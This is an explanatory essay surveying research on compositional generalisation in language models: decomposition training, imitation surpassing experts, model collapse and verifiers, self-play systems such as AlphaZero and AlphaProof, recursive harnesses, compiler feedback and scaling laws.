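| Grid navigation, 2–13 rooms | 88.6% | 80.9% |
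| Bash, 2–6 commands | 94.9% | 88.1% |
| Two-step questions, 9B model | 63.4% | 59.2% |
| Four-step questions, 9B model | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Longest run, 11–83 symbols | 87.9% | 97.6% |
| Addition, 8–23 digits | 23.2% | 93.7% |

In grid navigation and Bash, where the rule is always valid, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained model did with the rule. Training mostly taught the model to solve problems without the split, which is a real gain in ability, but the researchers had already specified how to combine the parts.

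The addition result is the best evidence that a model can learn to solve problems that the rule gets wrong. The rule fails on most long sums, but training on the minority where it works produced a model that could solve nearly all long sums. The longest-run result supports the same conclusion less strongly, because the starting model could already solve many longer strings.

The results on four-step questions are harder to interpret. About 37% of the 9B model's four-step labels had a correct final answer but at least one intermediate answer that differed from the reference, sometimes perhaps only in wording. The model may have learned partly to find plausible answers in the passages without following every step.

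None of these experiments tests whether a model can itself find a useful way to split a problem. Christiano and colleagues expected that a sufficiently capable model could eventually take over choosing the subquestions. It would then also have to notice when its way of combining the answers fails, as Shin and colleagues did for carries, and do so without a correct answer to compare against.

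## When machine-generated data takes a model past its source

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model that learns by imitation can sometimes score higher on a task than the best of the experts whose output it learned from. They call this "transcendence". Whether it involves combining skills depends on how the model outperforms those experts.

### Outplaying the players

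Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on records of human games from the chess site Lichess. The models saw only the moves and results as text, never the rules or the board. Separate models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The 1000 and 1300 models played at about 1500, but only at a low sampling temperature.

Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable options. At temperature τ, the usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the good move, and the rest make one of six different mistakes, 10% each. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly plays as follows:

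| Temperature | Chance of the good move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 98% |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% |

At temperature 1, the model plays like an average of the players, and Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, such an average can't beat the best player. At temperatures close to zero, the model in effect plays the move the players choose most often. This works because the players who miss the good move make different mistakes. If 60% of them made the same mistake, the model would make it every time and do worse than the average player.

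The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in its training moves. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated one in more than random mistakes. That would explain the result, since voting can remove mistakes but can't add knowledge that most of the voters lack.

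The model still has to generalise, because most positions in the data after about move 15 are unique and it must learn from similar ones. But Zhang and colleagues claim only that the effect removes errors, and they say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Voting, choosing and combining

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from, one of which is removing noise. They tested all three using simulated experts that wrote down facts about fictional people and places with varying accuracy.

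The noise experiment worked like the chess vote. Each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, yet a fine-tuned GPT-2 got over 80% of the facts right when sampled at low temperature.

A model can also learn which expert to follow on which subject. This helps even when non-experts share the same misconceptions, as long as experts write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. A model that reproduces the mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time in both fields, while each expert averages 50% across the two. This kind of breadth probably accounts for most of a chatbot's apparent superiority to any single person, since a chatbot can discuss both law and cryptography without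 connecting them.

Only combining knowledge from different experts is composition. Abreu and colleagues tested it with two-step questions that needed one fact from each of two experts, so no single expert could answer them. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step examples in which both facts came from the same expert. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the questions that needed two experts, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, and rewording the single facts in several ways raised accuracy to 37%.

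When the model wrote down the middle entity first, it got over 60% right. Abreu and colleagues classify this as choosing the right expert, because each step has an expert who knows the answer. It is still composition by the strict definition, and the model reaches a conclusion that no expert could have given.

### When the output becomes the data

A low temperature helps in chess because rare moves are often mistakes. In ordinary text, rare items also include unusual facts and unusual combinations of skills. If a model's output becomes the next model's training data, these facts and combinations can disappear permanently.

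*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024) describes model collapse, which can occur when each generation of a model is trained on data generated by earlier ones. The model first loses rare cases, and after enough generations its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

Sampling alone can make a rare expression disappear from a chain of models, even if every model copies the frequencies in its training data exactly. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains the expression, and each new model trains on 1,000 sentences sampled from its predecessor. The chance that the first sample misses the expression is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it does, the next model never uses the expression, so no later model can learn it. The chance that the expression has disappeared rises to about 53% after two generations and 84% after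 ten.

Shumailov and colleagues proved a similar result for a bell curve that is re-estimated in each generation from the previous generation's samples. The spread shrinks to zero, while the expected squared distance from the original curve grows without limit. They also repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on text from its predecessors. It got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, but only slightly when they mixed a random 10% of the original data back in each time. They generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which may have sped up the loss of rare ones.

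Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that nobody deletes the old data when new data arrive. They compared replacing the data with adding to them, in a simple model that fits a line to noisy points. If c is the squared error after training on the original data, the error after n generations is

replacing: c × n

accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ c × π²/6

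When data accumulate, generation i contributes only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds c/i² to the squared error. After 100 generations, the added error totals about 1.63c, compared with 100c when data do not accumulate.

Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly. They got steadily worse when machine-generated text replaced the earlier data, and did so faster at a low sampling temperature, but they didn't get worse when the new text was added to the earlier data. With images of faces, however, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

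Gerstgrasser and colleagues respond to the fear of model collapse by showing that keeping the original data limits the damage. But keeping that data doesn't take a model past its source. In their line-fitting model, every later generation is still somewhat worse than the first.

### The dispute since then

Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. The 2025 paper concludes that developers can avoid the most dramatic scenarios through ordinary practice. It isn't a neutral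 review, since Schaeffer also co-wrote the 2024 reply, but it concedes that the loss of rare data is a real threat, which is the point that matters most for unusual combinations of skills.

More recently, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) examined how much real data is enough. It studies a bell curve estimated from a growing pool of real and generated samples, with no labels to tell them apart. If every new batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small, the estimate converges to the true curve. It can converge even if that share shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough.

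The error can take a very long time to shrink, though. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, the average squared error in the estimated mean falls as fast as it would with real data alone, so doubling the pool roughly halves the error. If 90% is synthetic, the paper's equations imply that halving the error eventually takes a pool about 32 times as large.

Other results are less reassuring. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) also proves that accumulation can prevent collapse under standard assumptions. But it constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions, where collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) cites a finding called "strong model collapse", in which even a small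 share of synthetic data stops a model from improving as its dataset grows.

That finding seems to contradict Turgeman and Tirer's, but their different assumptions probably explain much of the disagreement. If the synthetic data come from a source with fixed errors, more data repeat those errors. In Turgeman and Tirer's setting, each new generator also learns from fresh real samples, so its errors shrink.

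There are fewer large experiments than theorems on this question. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested many mixtures of real and synthetic text at scale, but for only one round of training, while the claim that models collapse concerns many rounds. *It's All Training* (2026) describes language models trained entirely on text that other models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. These came within 5 percentage points of Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on open-ended ones, after training on less than a fiftieth as much text. They did much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. Synthetic text can evidently be very efficient training material, but here it passed on what Wikipedia and larger models already contained.

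### What a checker adds

None of this lets a model reliably improve on its source, which requires some way to separate its good outputs from its bad ones. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that a model trained on 10 million unchecked synthetic examples, 50 times as many as its generator had learned from, still did worse than the generator. Checking the examples before training consistently improved performance.

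Checking a model's outputs adds information the model didn't have. Training can then make a rare but successful combination of skills common, as in RL. Without a checker, the same combination is likely to disappear.

The checker's accuracy also limits how far the model can improve. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a checker that accepts or rejects each generated example using a possibly mistaken estimate of the truth. They prove that repeated training moves the model towards that estimate. For example, suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, but the checker's estimate is 10.5. A model that starts at 8 improves until it reaches 10, then gets slightly worse as it settles at 10.5. A model that starts at 10.2 gets worse from the beginning, because moving towards 10.5 takes it further from 10.

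In an experiment with handwritten digits, a model started with 500 real images and then trained on its own filtered output for 40 rounds. By the end, its images looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, they degraded badly.

### Where the new information comes from

The best-known systems that learn from their own output use checks that are much more reliable than this.

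DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and its network learned to predict the move the search chose and the result of the game. The search usually chose better moves than the network alone, so each round of training gave the network better moves to imitate, and the improved network made the search better. Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaZero far surpassed earlier champion programs such as Stockfish, whereas their own models, which only imitated people, levelled off at a rating of about 1500.

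STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, is much like rejection fine-tuning in that a language model trains on its own reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model gets a question wrong, it is also given the correct answer and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. Checking attempts against an answer key may not be enough to teach the model a longer combination of skills, as Yuan and colleagues' experiment with rejection fine-tuning suggests.

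AlphaGeometry, a 2024 Google DeepMind system, learned from proofs that a program had generated. The program drew random diagrams, used fixed rules to deduce what followed from them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs needed an extra point or line that wasn't in the theorem's statement. A language model learned to propose these additions, including for theorems it hadn't seen, and the program did the remaining deduction. The program therefore did most of the chaining, much as the researchers' joining rule did part of the composing for Shin and colleagues' models.

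AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Another model first translated a large collection of human problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and learned from the ones that passed the check. For very hard problems, it also practised on model-generated variations of the problem. Here the model does have to find the chain of steps, and a proof that passes is valid even if no person has written one like it.

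*Absolute Zero* (2025) goes further by having the model write its own coding tasks. Suppose it writes a program that reverses a list and then drops the first item, which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 1]. The program can become three kinds of task: predict the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples of what it does. Running the code determines the correct output and filters out programs that fail, are unsafe or give different results each time. Each new program can combine familiar operations in a way the model has not practised.

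| System | What it began with | Where new information enters | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules and an untrained network | Results of finished games | Nothing about who won, but it needs exact rules |
| STaR | A pretrained model, a few worked examples, questions with answers | The answer key | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| AlphaGeometry | Deduction rules and an untrained language model | Deductions from random diagrams | Geometry that its rules don't cover |
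| AlphaProof | A pretrained model and human problems | Lean's check of each proof | Whether the translation matches the original problem |
| *Absolute Zero* | A pretrained model | Results of running the code | Whether a task is worth practising |

The "zero" in AlphaZero and Absolute Zero means different things. AlphaZero used no human games, so its skill can't have come from imitating people. Absolute Zero starts from a language model trained on human text and code, and only its practice tasks are free of human data. Its success wouldn't show whether the model was combining skills in new ways or becoming more reliable at combinations it learned in pretraining. Comparisons of models before and after RL have the same problem.

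These methods are much harder to use for an essay, a business plan or a medical recommendation. No program can tell whether an essay's argument is good, and a treatment's outcome may take years to appear and depend on many other things. Developers can use another model as a judge, but Yi and colleagues' result suggests that the learner would drift towards the judge's opinions, including its mistakes. If the judge scores confident prose slightly higher, for example, many rounds of training could make the learner sound very confident without making it more accurate.

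A judge can also reduce variety. Yi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which repeatedly selecting the outputs with the highest reward eventually leaves only those outputs. That is harmless if there is one right answer, but an unfamiliar combination of skills might score badly at first, or the judge might miss that it is good. STaR's answer key would accept such a solution if the final answer was correct, but a judge that relies on resemblance to good human work might well reject it.

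## Systems that split a task into familiar pieces

The training methods described so far change a model's parameters so that it can solve a larger problem by itself. Software can instead split the problem at run time, send the model one piece at a time and join the answers. Shin and colleagues' starting model couldn't solve any of the long grid routes whole, but it solved most of them when a program split them up this way. The system as a whole carries out the chain of skills, so no single call to the model has to include all of it.

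### Least-to-most prompting

An early version needed only carefully written prompts. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) showed a model a few examples of how to split a problem and had it split a new one. The model then solved the parts in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next.

One task was to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The examples had two or three words, and the tests had up to 12. With least-to-most prompting, the model worked through longer and longer portions of the list, adding one letter each time to its previous answer. A GPT-3 model got 74% of the 12-word lists right with this method, compared with 32% with ordinary chain of thought. Between four and 12 words, each extra word reduced accuracy by about 3% of its previous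 value with least-to-most prompting and by about 11% with chain of thought. Most of the remaining errors came from dropping or repeating a letter when joining them.

The method also scored 99.7% on the length split of SCAN, where Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network had scored 20.8%. Without the splitting step, accuracy fell to 16.2%, even though the prompt contained the same examples of how to translate commands into actions, so the splitting made the difference. But people had written eight examples of how to split a command, and had chosen the 14 translation examples to cover the whole language. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use the splitting method it was given on longer problems than it has been shown, but not that it can find such a method itself.

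### A program that calls the model

The software around a model, called a harness, controls what each call to the model contains and which tools the model can use. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a harness in which the model writes its own procedure for splitting the task. The harness stores a long input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the question and a few facts about the input, such as its length. The model writes code to inspect the input, cut it up and send pieces to further model calls. The answers stay in variables, and the model sees only what its code prints, up to a limit.

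With GPT-5, the benefit depended on the task. On questions about nearly all pairs of entries in a list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the input directly, 44 when it could run code on the input, and 58 when the code could also call a model. On questions that needed only a few documents out of a thousand, keeping the input out of the prompt was enough. A coding agent that kept the input in a file scored 94%, and the recursive harness scored 91%.

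Zhang and colleagues studied the same harness further in 2026. Their hypothesis is that a task can be new as a whole while every call within it is familiar. In one of their tests, the input is a file of 6,374 general-knowledge questions. The model must say whether the answer is more often a "human being" or an "entity", but the file doesn't label the questions. A Qwen3 model that had trained on files of 787 questions solved the task as follows:

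1. It printed the first 500 characters and saw that each line contained a date, a user and a question.
2. It wrote code to extract the questions, then tried out a classification prompt on a small sample.
3. It divided the questions into 319 batches of up to 20 and sent each batch to a separate call, which returned a category for every question.
4. Its code counted 1,442 questions about human beings and 568 about entities.
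5. Six questions had come back as "country", which wasn't one of the allowed categories. The model tested its prompt again and counted these six as locations.
6. It answered that "human being" was more common, which was correct.

The model had used almost the same program in training, with 41 calls instead of 321. This way of combining answers can also give the right result when some of them are wrong. Calls on the long files labelled only about 84% of questions correctly, but many labels can be wrong without reversing a lead of 1,442 to 568. In the grid task, by contrast, one wrong room made the whole route wrong.

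### Short training tasks and long tests

Zhang and colleagues used RL to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They compared the recursive harness with the bare model, which reads the whole input as its prompt, and with two other harnesses. One lets the model run code but not make further calls. The other, Pi, is a coding agent that can pass work to helper agents. The table shows scores out of 100 on the long versions, after training on a mixture of the six short tasks.

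| Task | Times longer | Bare model | Pi | Code only | Recursive harness (before → after training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden items | 64 | 1 | 33 | 56 | 2 → 88 |
| Following links in a network | 2–8 | 8 | 12 | 84 | 30 → 98 |
| Mixed questions on long documents | 8 | 37 | 20 | 28 | 26 → 40 |
| Labelling and counting | 8 | 32 | 20 | 0 | 32 → 60 |
| Labelling and pairing | 4 | 28 | 1 | 34 | 18 → 75 |
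| Choosing the best answer | 16 | 36 | 10 | 32 | 24 → 46 |

The recursive harness did best on all six tasks, but its lead on the mixed questions is too small to mean much. The test sets had only 20 to 115 problems, and the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run. The bare model was also at a disadvantage when finding hidden items, because those inputs were 2 to 4 million tokens long, far longer than it was built to read.

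The network task hardly tests composition by the model. In the published example, the model wrote a few lines of code that would work on a network of any size, and the computer ran it without any further calls. Labelling is different because ordinary code can't judge what a question means, which is probably why the code-only harness did so badly at labelling and counting.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models in one domain and tested them in another that called for the same kind of solution. They trained one model to rank tweets by the stance they implied, then tested it on ranking chatbot conversations by the kind of error they contained. In a successful run, it used the same program for both, scoring each document from 1 to 10 in a separate call and sorting the results. The recursive harness transferred best in all three experiments. The model trained on the six-task mixture also improved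 on these tests, from 36 to 56 at labelling spam, from 12 to 30 at ranking mathematics problems and from 7 to 19 at ranking conversations. The bare model gained at most 4 points on any test.

### Where harnesses failed

A procedure that resembles a successful one can still be wrong. In a training task with 787 unlabelled questions, Pi told a helper to count the questions in each of two categories with a text search. The helper returned counts of 12 and 1, and comparing them happened to give the right answer, which earned the full reward. With 6,374 questions, Pi made the same two requests, got the same counts and gave the same answer, which was now wrong.

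A harness can also make a model worse. On eight harder benchmarks, the untrained 30-billion-parameter model averaged 22.6 on its own and 15.3 in the recursive harness, where it often ran out of turns. The newer Qwen3.8 27B improved from 30.5 to 46.1 in the same harness. A model has to be good enough at writing programs to benefit from the harness, so the software doesn't do the composing by itself.

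RL on the six short tasks raised the weaker model's average on these benchmarks by 7 points, which only brought it back to the bare model's level. It raised the stronger model's average by 2.4 points. The learned skills carried over well to longer versions of the same tasks, but much less to tasks that needed a different decomposition.

### The 26.9% gain

The study's best-known result is that the 27-billion-parameter model's average score on those eight benchmarks rose from 46.1 to 58.5 points, a relative gain of 26.9%. The gain came from fine-tuning, not from RL on short tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, looked at separate examples of each benchmark, proposed a program for solving them and built artificial tasks that the same program could solve. Zhang and colleagues then generated solutions to these tasks, with the program as a hint, and fine-tuned the model on about 9,500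 of the resulting transcripts. The trained model made further calls in 97% of runs, up from 43%, and needed about a third as many turns.

Much of the decomposition therefore came from Opus. The gains were also uneven, averaging 2.2 points on the three benchmarks whose instructions shared almost no wording with the artificial tasks and 18.5 on the other five. The shared wording didn't leak answers, because the documents were different, and the model already scored 85 on one of the three, which left less room for improvement. Still, the pattern suggests that the model mostly learned which program suits which kind of request. However, RL on the artificial tasks without hints raised the average by 6.8 points, so the model could achieve more than half of the improvement by trial and error.

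Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the trained model could combine whole solutions. They took 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and linked them in chains of four, so that each correct answer unlocked the next task. If successes were independent, the model would finish about 90% of these chains. It finished 55.2% when it worked through all four tasks in one transcript, and 47.2% when it was able and instructed to hand each new task to a fresh call. After training on artificial chains that demonstrated the handoff, it finished 77.5%, which suggests that it had to learn to use the better decomposition even when the software made it available.

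### Learning from a compiler's error messages

Some harnesses give the model feedback on its mistakes instead of splitting the task. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 56 exercises in the programming language Idris. Idris has about 2,300 public repositories on GitHub, compared with 24 million for Python. GPT-5's code was run through a compiler, which translates a program into a form the computer can run and reports any violations of the language's rules.

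| Help given to GPT-5 | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22 (39%) |
| Failed tests from the exercise website, one round or five | 27 (48%) |
| A guide to common errors, written by GPT-5 | 30 (54%) |
| The Idris reference manual | 34 (61%) |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 (96%) |

GPT-5 solved 45 of 50 corresponding exercises in Python, so it could usually work out the logic. Its most common errors in Idris were undefined or ambiguous names. Once a program compiled, it usually needed few further corrections. On the two exercises GPT-5 never solved, its fixes kept causing new errors.

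This is composition in the looser sense, because GPT-5 combined programming logic it knew from other languages with the rules of Idris. It's much less clear that the combination was new. Some Idris code is on the web, though it is rare, and Li and Krishnamachari acknowledge that GPT-5 may have seen solutions to these exercises in training. The sample prompt in their paper also includes a working solution to its exercise.

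Some of the improvement may also come from trying again, since pass@k rises with more attempts. Li and Krishnamachari didn't test 20 fresh attempts without error messages, which would have separated the effect of retrying from the effect of the messages. Five rounds of feedback from the exercise website did no better than one, so the content of the compiler's messages probably mattered, but the study doesn't show how much.

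ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’* takes its title from a remark by Krishnamachari. The claim is true in the sense that the compiler supplied information GPT-5 had lacked or failed to use. But GPT-5's parameters didn't change, so without the compiler's messages it would presumably make the same kinds of mistakes in its next session. The article also quotes Krishnamachari as saying that such improvement depends on clear and correct feedback.

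### Does the model compose, or does the system?

There is a good case for judging an AI system as a whole, just as we give a person credit for multiplying large numbers on paper. People mostly use models inside a harness. A chain of thought already moves intermediate results out of the network and into text, which in theory lets a transformer carry out any efficient algorithm. Storing those results in a program's variables doesn't seem different in principle. On this view, a system that answers a new kind of question by joining familiar calls has composed skills, whichever part of it did the joining.

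The opposing view is that finding the decomposition is the hard part. Once someone has worked out that a question about 6,374 items can become 319 small labelling jobs and a count, the plan is easy to carry out. We can then learn little about the model from a success unless we know where the plan came from. People demonstrated the decomposition in least-to-most prompting, and Opus proposed it in the training behind the 26.9% gain. In the experiments on short tasks, the model wrote its own programs, but its instructions told it to delegate and recommended batches of about 20 calls. Removing most of this advice made little difference on five of the six tasks, which suggests that the model found those decompositions largely by itself.

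I think the first view is right for predicting what a deployed system can do. On that view, a score measures the model and harness together, which matters for benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3, where the choice of harness has a large effect. But if the aim is to learn whether training on human-made data gives a model a general ability to combine skills, the second view identifies what needs testing. The small gain from short tasks to the harder benchmarks is evidence that this ability is still limited, at least in models of this size.

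A better test would use tasks whose decomposition appears in neither the prompt nor the harness training. The same model would attempt them twice in the same harness, once with a working decomposition supplied and once without. If it did well only with the decomposition, its weakness would be in finding the plan. If it failed both times, it probably couldn't solve the pieces or join them reliably, even with a working plan.

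## How composition changes with data and scale

Without further training, one Qwen model improved in the recursive harness while an older one of similar size got worse, so the difference probably came from their original training. Researchers can predict quite precisely how a model's average prediction error falls with more parameters, data and computing power, but they know much less about how its ability to combine skills changes.

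### What the scaling law covers

In the scaling law that Arora and Goyal used, increasing both parameters and training tokens tenfold roughly halves the excess loss, the removable part of the prediction error. Training compute, the amount of calculation, is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving the excess loss takes about 100 times as much compute.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave a far higher figure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said that halving the error takes a million times the compute. This matches an older form of the law, in which the whole error is proportional to compute^(−0.05), so halving it takes 2^20 (about a million) times the compute. Progress looks slower under that form because it has no separate term for the unpredictability of language.

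Both laws describe an average over all tokens, which can hide a large change in composition. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on combining two skills, and a larger model goes from guessing among 20 words to certainty on those tokens. This lowers the loss on each of them by ln 20, or about 3, but lowers the average loss by only 0.003. By the formula, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has an excess loss of about 0.25, so learning to combine those skills perfectly would hardly change its loss.

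### Common skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain the law in terms of skills. They assume that a network's knowledge comes in separate chunks, that it learns the most frequently used chunks first, and that frequency falls off as a power of rank. If the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), a model that has learned only the first n skills has an excess loss proportional to

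1/(n+1)^(1+α) + 1/(n+2)^(1+α) + … ≈ 1/(α × n^α)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to model size N, and excess loss falls as N^(−α). If a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, n grows more slowly with the number of training tokens D, as D^(1/(1+α)), because each further skill is rarer than the last. Excess loss then falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

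The formula that Arora and Goyal used has an exponent of 0.34 for parameters. From this, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.25 for data, fairly close to the fitted value of 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on toy data, then used the gradients of language models to sort the models' behaviour into skills. They found, tentatively, that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow the power law that the theory requires.

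*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

The implications for composition depend on what counts as one skill. If "name someone's wife, then give her year of birth" is a separate skill, a model has to see it often enough in training to learn it, so it learns rare combinations late or never. But if the skill is the general routine of using one fact to look up another, it helps with a great deal of text, so a model should learn it early and could then combine rare facts it had learned separately. Michaud and colleagues' theory is compatible with both views. Wang and colleagues' experiments with two-step facts suggest something in between, since their model developed a general routine but could use a fact in the second step only if that fact had appeared in the second step during training.

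### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models, for example, did very badly at short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. If abilities appear without warning, a model might combine skills that all earlier models failed to combine.

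Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed cases involved two all-or-nothing measures, one of which gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string, it improved smoothly.

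A chain of steps produces the same effect. Suppose the error rate per step halves each time parameters and data grow tenfold, as excess loss roughly does, and that errors are independent. Success on a chain is then the single-step rate multiplied by itself once per step:

| Parameters and data | One step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 10× | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
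| 100× | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 1,000× | 97.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 10,000× | 98.8% | 88% | 53% |
| 100,000× | 99.4% | 94% | 73% |

On a test of 200 fifty-step problems, the first model would solve none and the second about one. A researcher with only these two results would see no progress, even though the error rate per step had halved. The experiments on image generators described earlier showed this multiplicative pattern in real networks.

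Every model in the table combines steps equally well, and the models differ only in how well they perform each step. A sudden gain on a long task is therefore no evidence that a model has become better at composition. The gain is still real, even if performance on single steps improved smoothly, because someone who needs all 50 steps done has no use for a model that completes only 40.

The scoring argument also doesn't rule out real jumps in particular skills. In Michaud and colleagues' theory, a model acquires each skill abruptly, and the average looks smooth only because it covers so many skills.

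The compositionality gap detects changes in composition better because it excludes problems where the model gets any individual step wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a much smaller gap in large Llama 3 models than in the smallest one. Greater accuracy on individual steps can't explain this difference, so it is fairly good evidence that larger models combine skills better, though it may also reflect more familiarity with the combined questions.

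### Which combinations the data cover

Early studies of scale gave mixed results. *-CFQ* (2020) used larger versions of CFQ, the test in which models translate questions into database queries. More data kept helping, but composition remained difficult at every training size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which larger pretrained models, after fine-tuning, did no better or did worse on new combinations than smaller ones. Performance improved with size when the models learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

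Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) had more control over the data in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Each of their tasks is a small network made by adding together a few modules, which are grids of numbers. A larger network receives an input and a description of the task, such as "use module A and module B", and has to produce the same output as the small one. Choosing six modules from 32 gives 906,192 possible sets, so training can't cover them all.

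Redhardt and colleagues trained standard feedforward networks, which are simpler than transformers, on some combinations of task modules and tested them on the rest. The number of training tasks needed for near-perfect results grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With enough data, larger networks also did consistently better on new combinations, even though a larger network can memorise more. They also prove that a network can approximate this family of tasks with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination takes exponentially many neurons. It is not known whether training always finds the smaller solution.

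The choice of training combinations mattered as much as their number. The networks did worse in three situations:

- A module never appeared in training.
- The modules fell into separate groups, and no training task combined modules from different groups.
- Some modules appeared only rarely. Making a few modules unusually common did no harm.

The second failure comes from the training data rather than the network. If training never combines the two groups, different rules for combining them fit the data equally well. Arora and Goyal's theory had the same difficulty with skill combinations that never occur in the same passage. A larger corpus doesn't help if it contains only more of the same combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) similarly found that, for images, the diversity of the training data drove success on new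 combinations and quantity did not.

Redhardt and colleagues' main result concerns tasks that add modules together, with no module depending on another's output. This is less demanding than composing modules in a chain, where each one uses the output of the one before.

### The cost of longer chains

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* measures how much data a small GPT-2-style model needs to follow chains of facts without writing out the intermediate steps. A four-step question might ask for the teacher of the instructor of the neighbour of Jennifer's boss. The training data contained every individual fact about 500 invented people, linked by 20 relations such as "teacher", and some of the possible questions. The researchers counted 80% accuracy on new questions as success.

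| Facts in the chain | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 (100,000 failed) | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million (1 million failed) | 12.5% |

The data requirement grew exponentially, by a factor of about ten for each additional fact. The model still generalised, since it needed a shrinking share of the possible questions.

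Most of this data requirement came from the variety of relations. With only one relation allowed in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for chains of four facts. Training on shorter chains first also reduced the amount of data needed, though the requirement still grew with chain length. Mixing short chains into the training data helped much less.

The test was also easier because it reused sequences of relations from training and changed only the starting points. With 20 relations there are 160,000 possible sequences of four, so 2 million random training questions include each one about 12 times, with different people. The paper doesn't test sequences that were missing from training.

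These data requirements are much smaller when a model can write out intermediate steps instead of answering at once, as was the case for two-step facts in Yao and colleagues' experiment. More data and written steps can therefore partly substitute for each other, and for long chains, writing out the steps takes far fewer resources than adding data.

### Rare concepts and shared procedures

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared the number of training images that matched each concept with how well models handled that concept without further training. It covered image generators and CLIP models trained on datasets of up to 400 million captioned images. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples grew by the same factor, so steady improvement takes exponentially more data.

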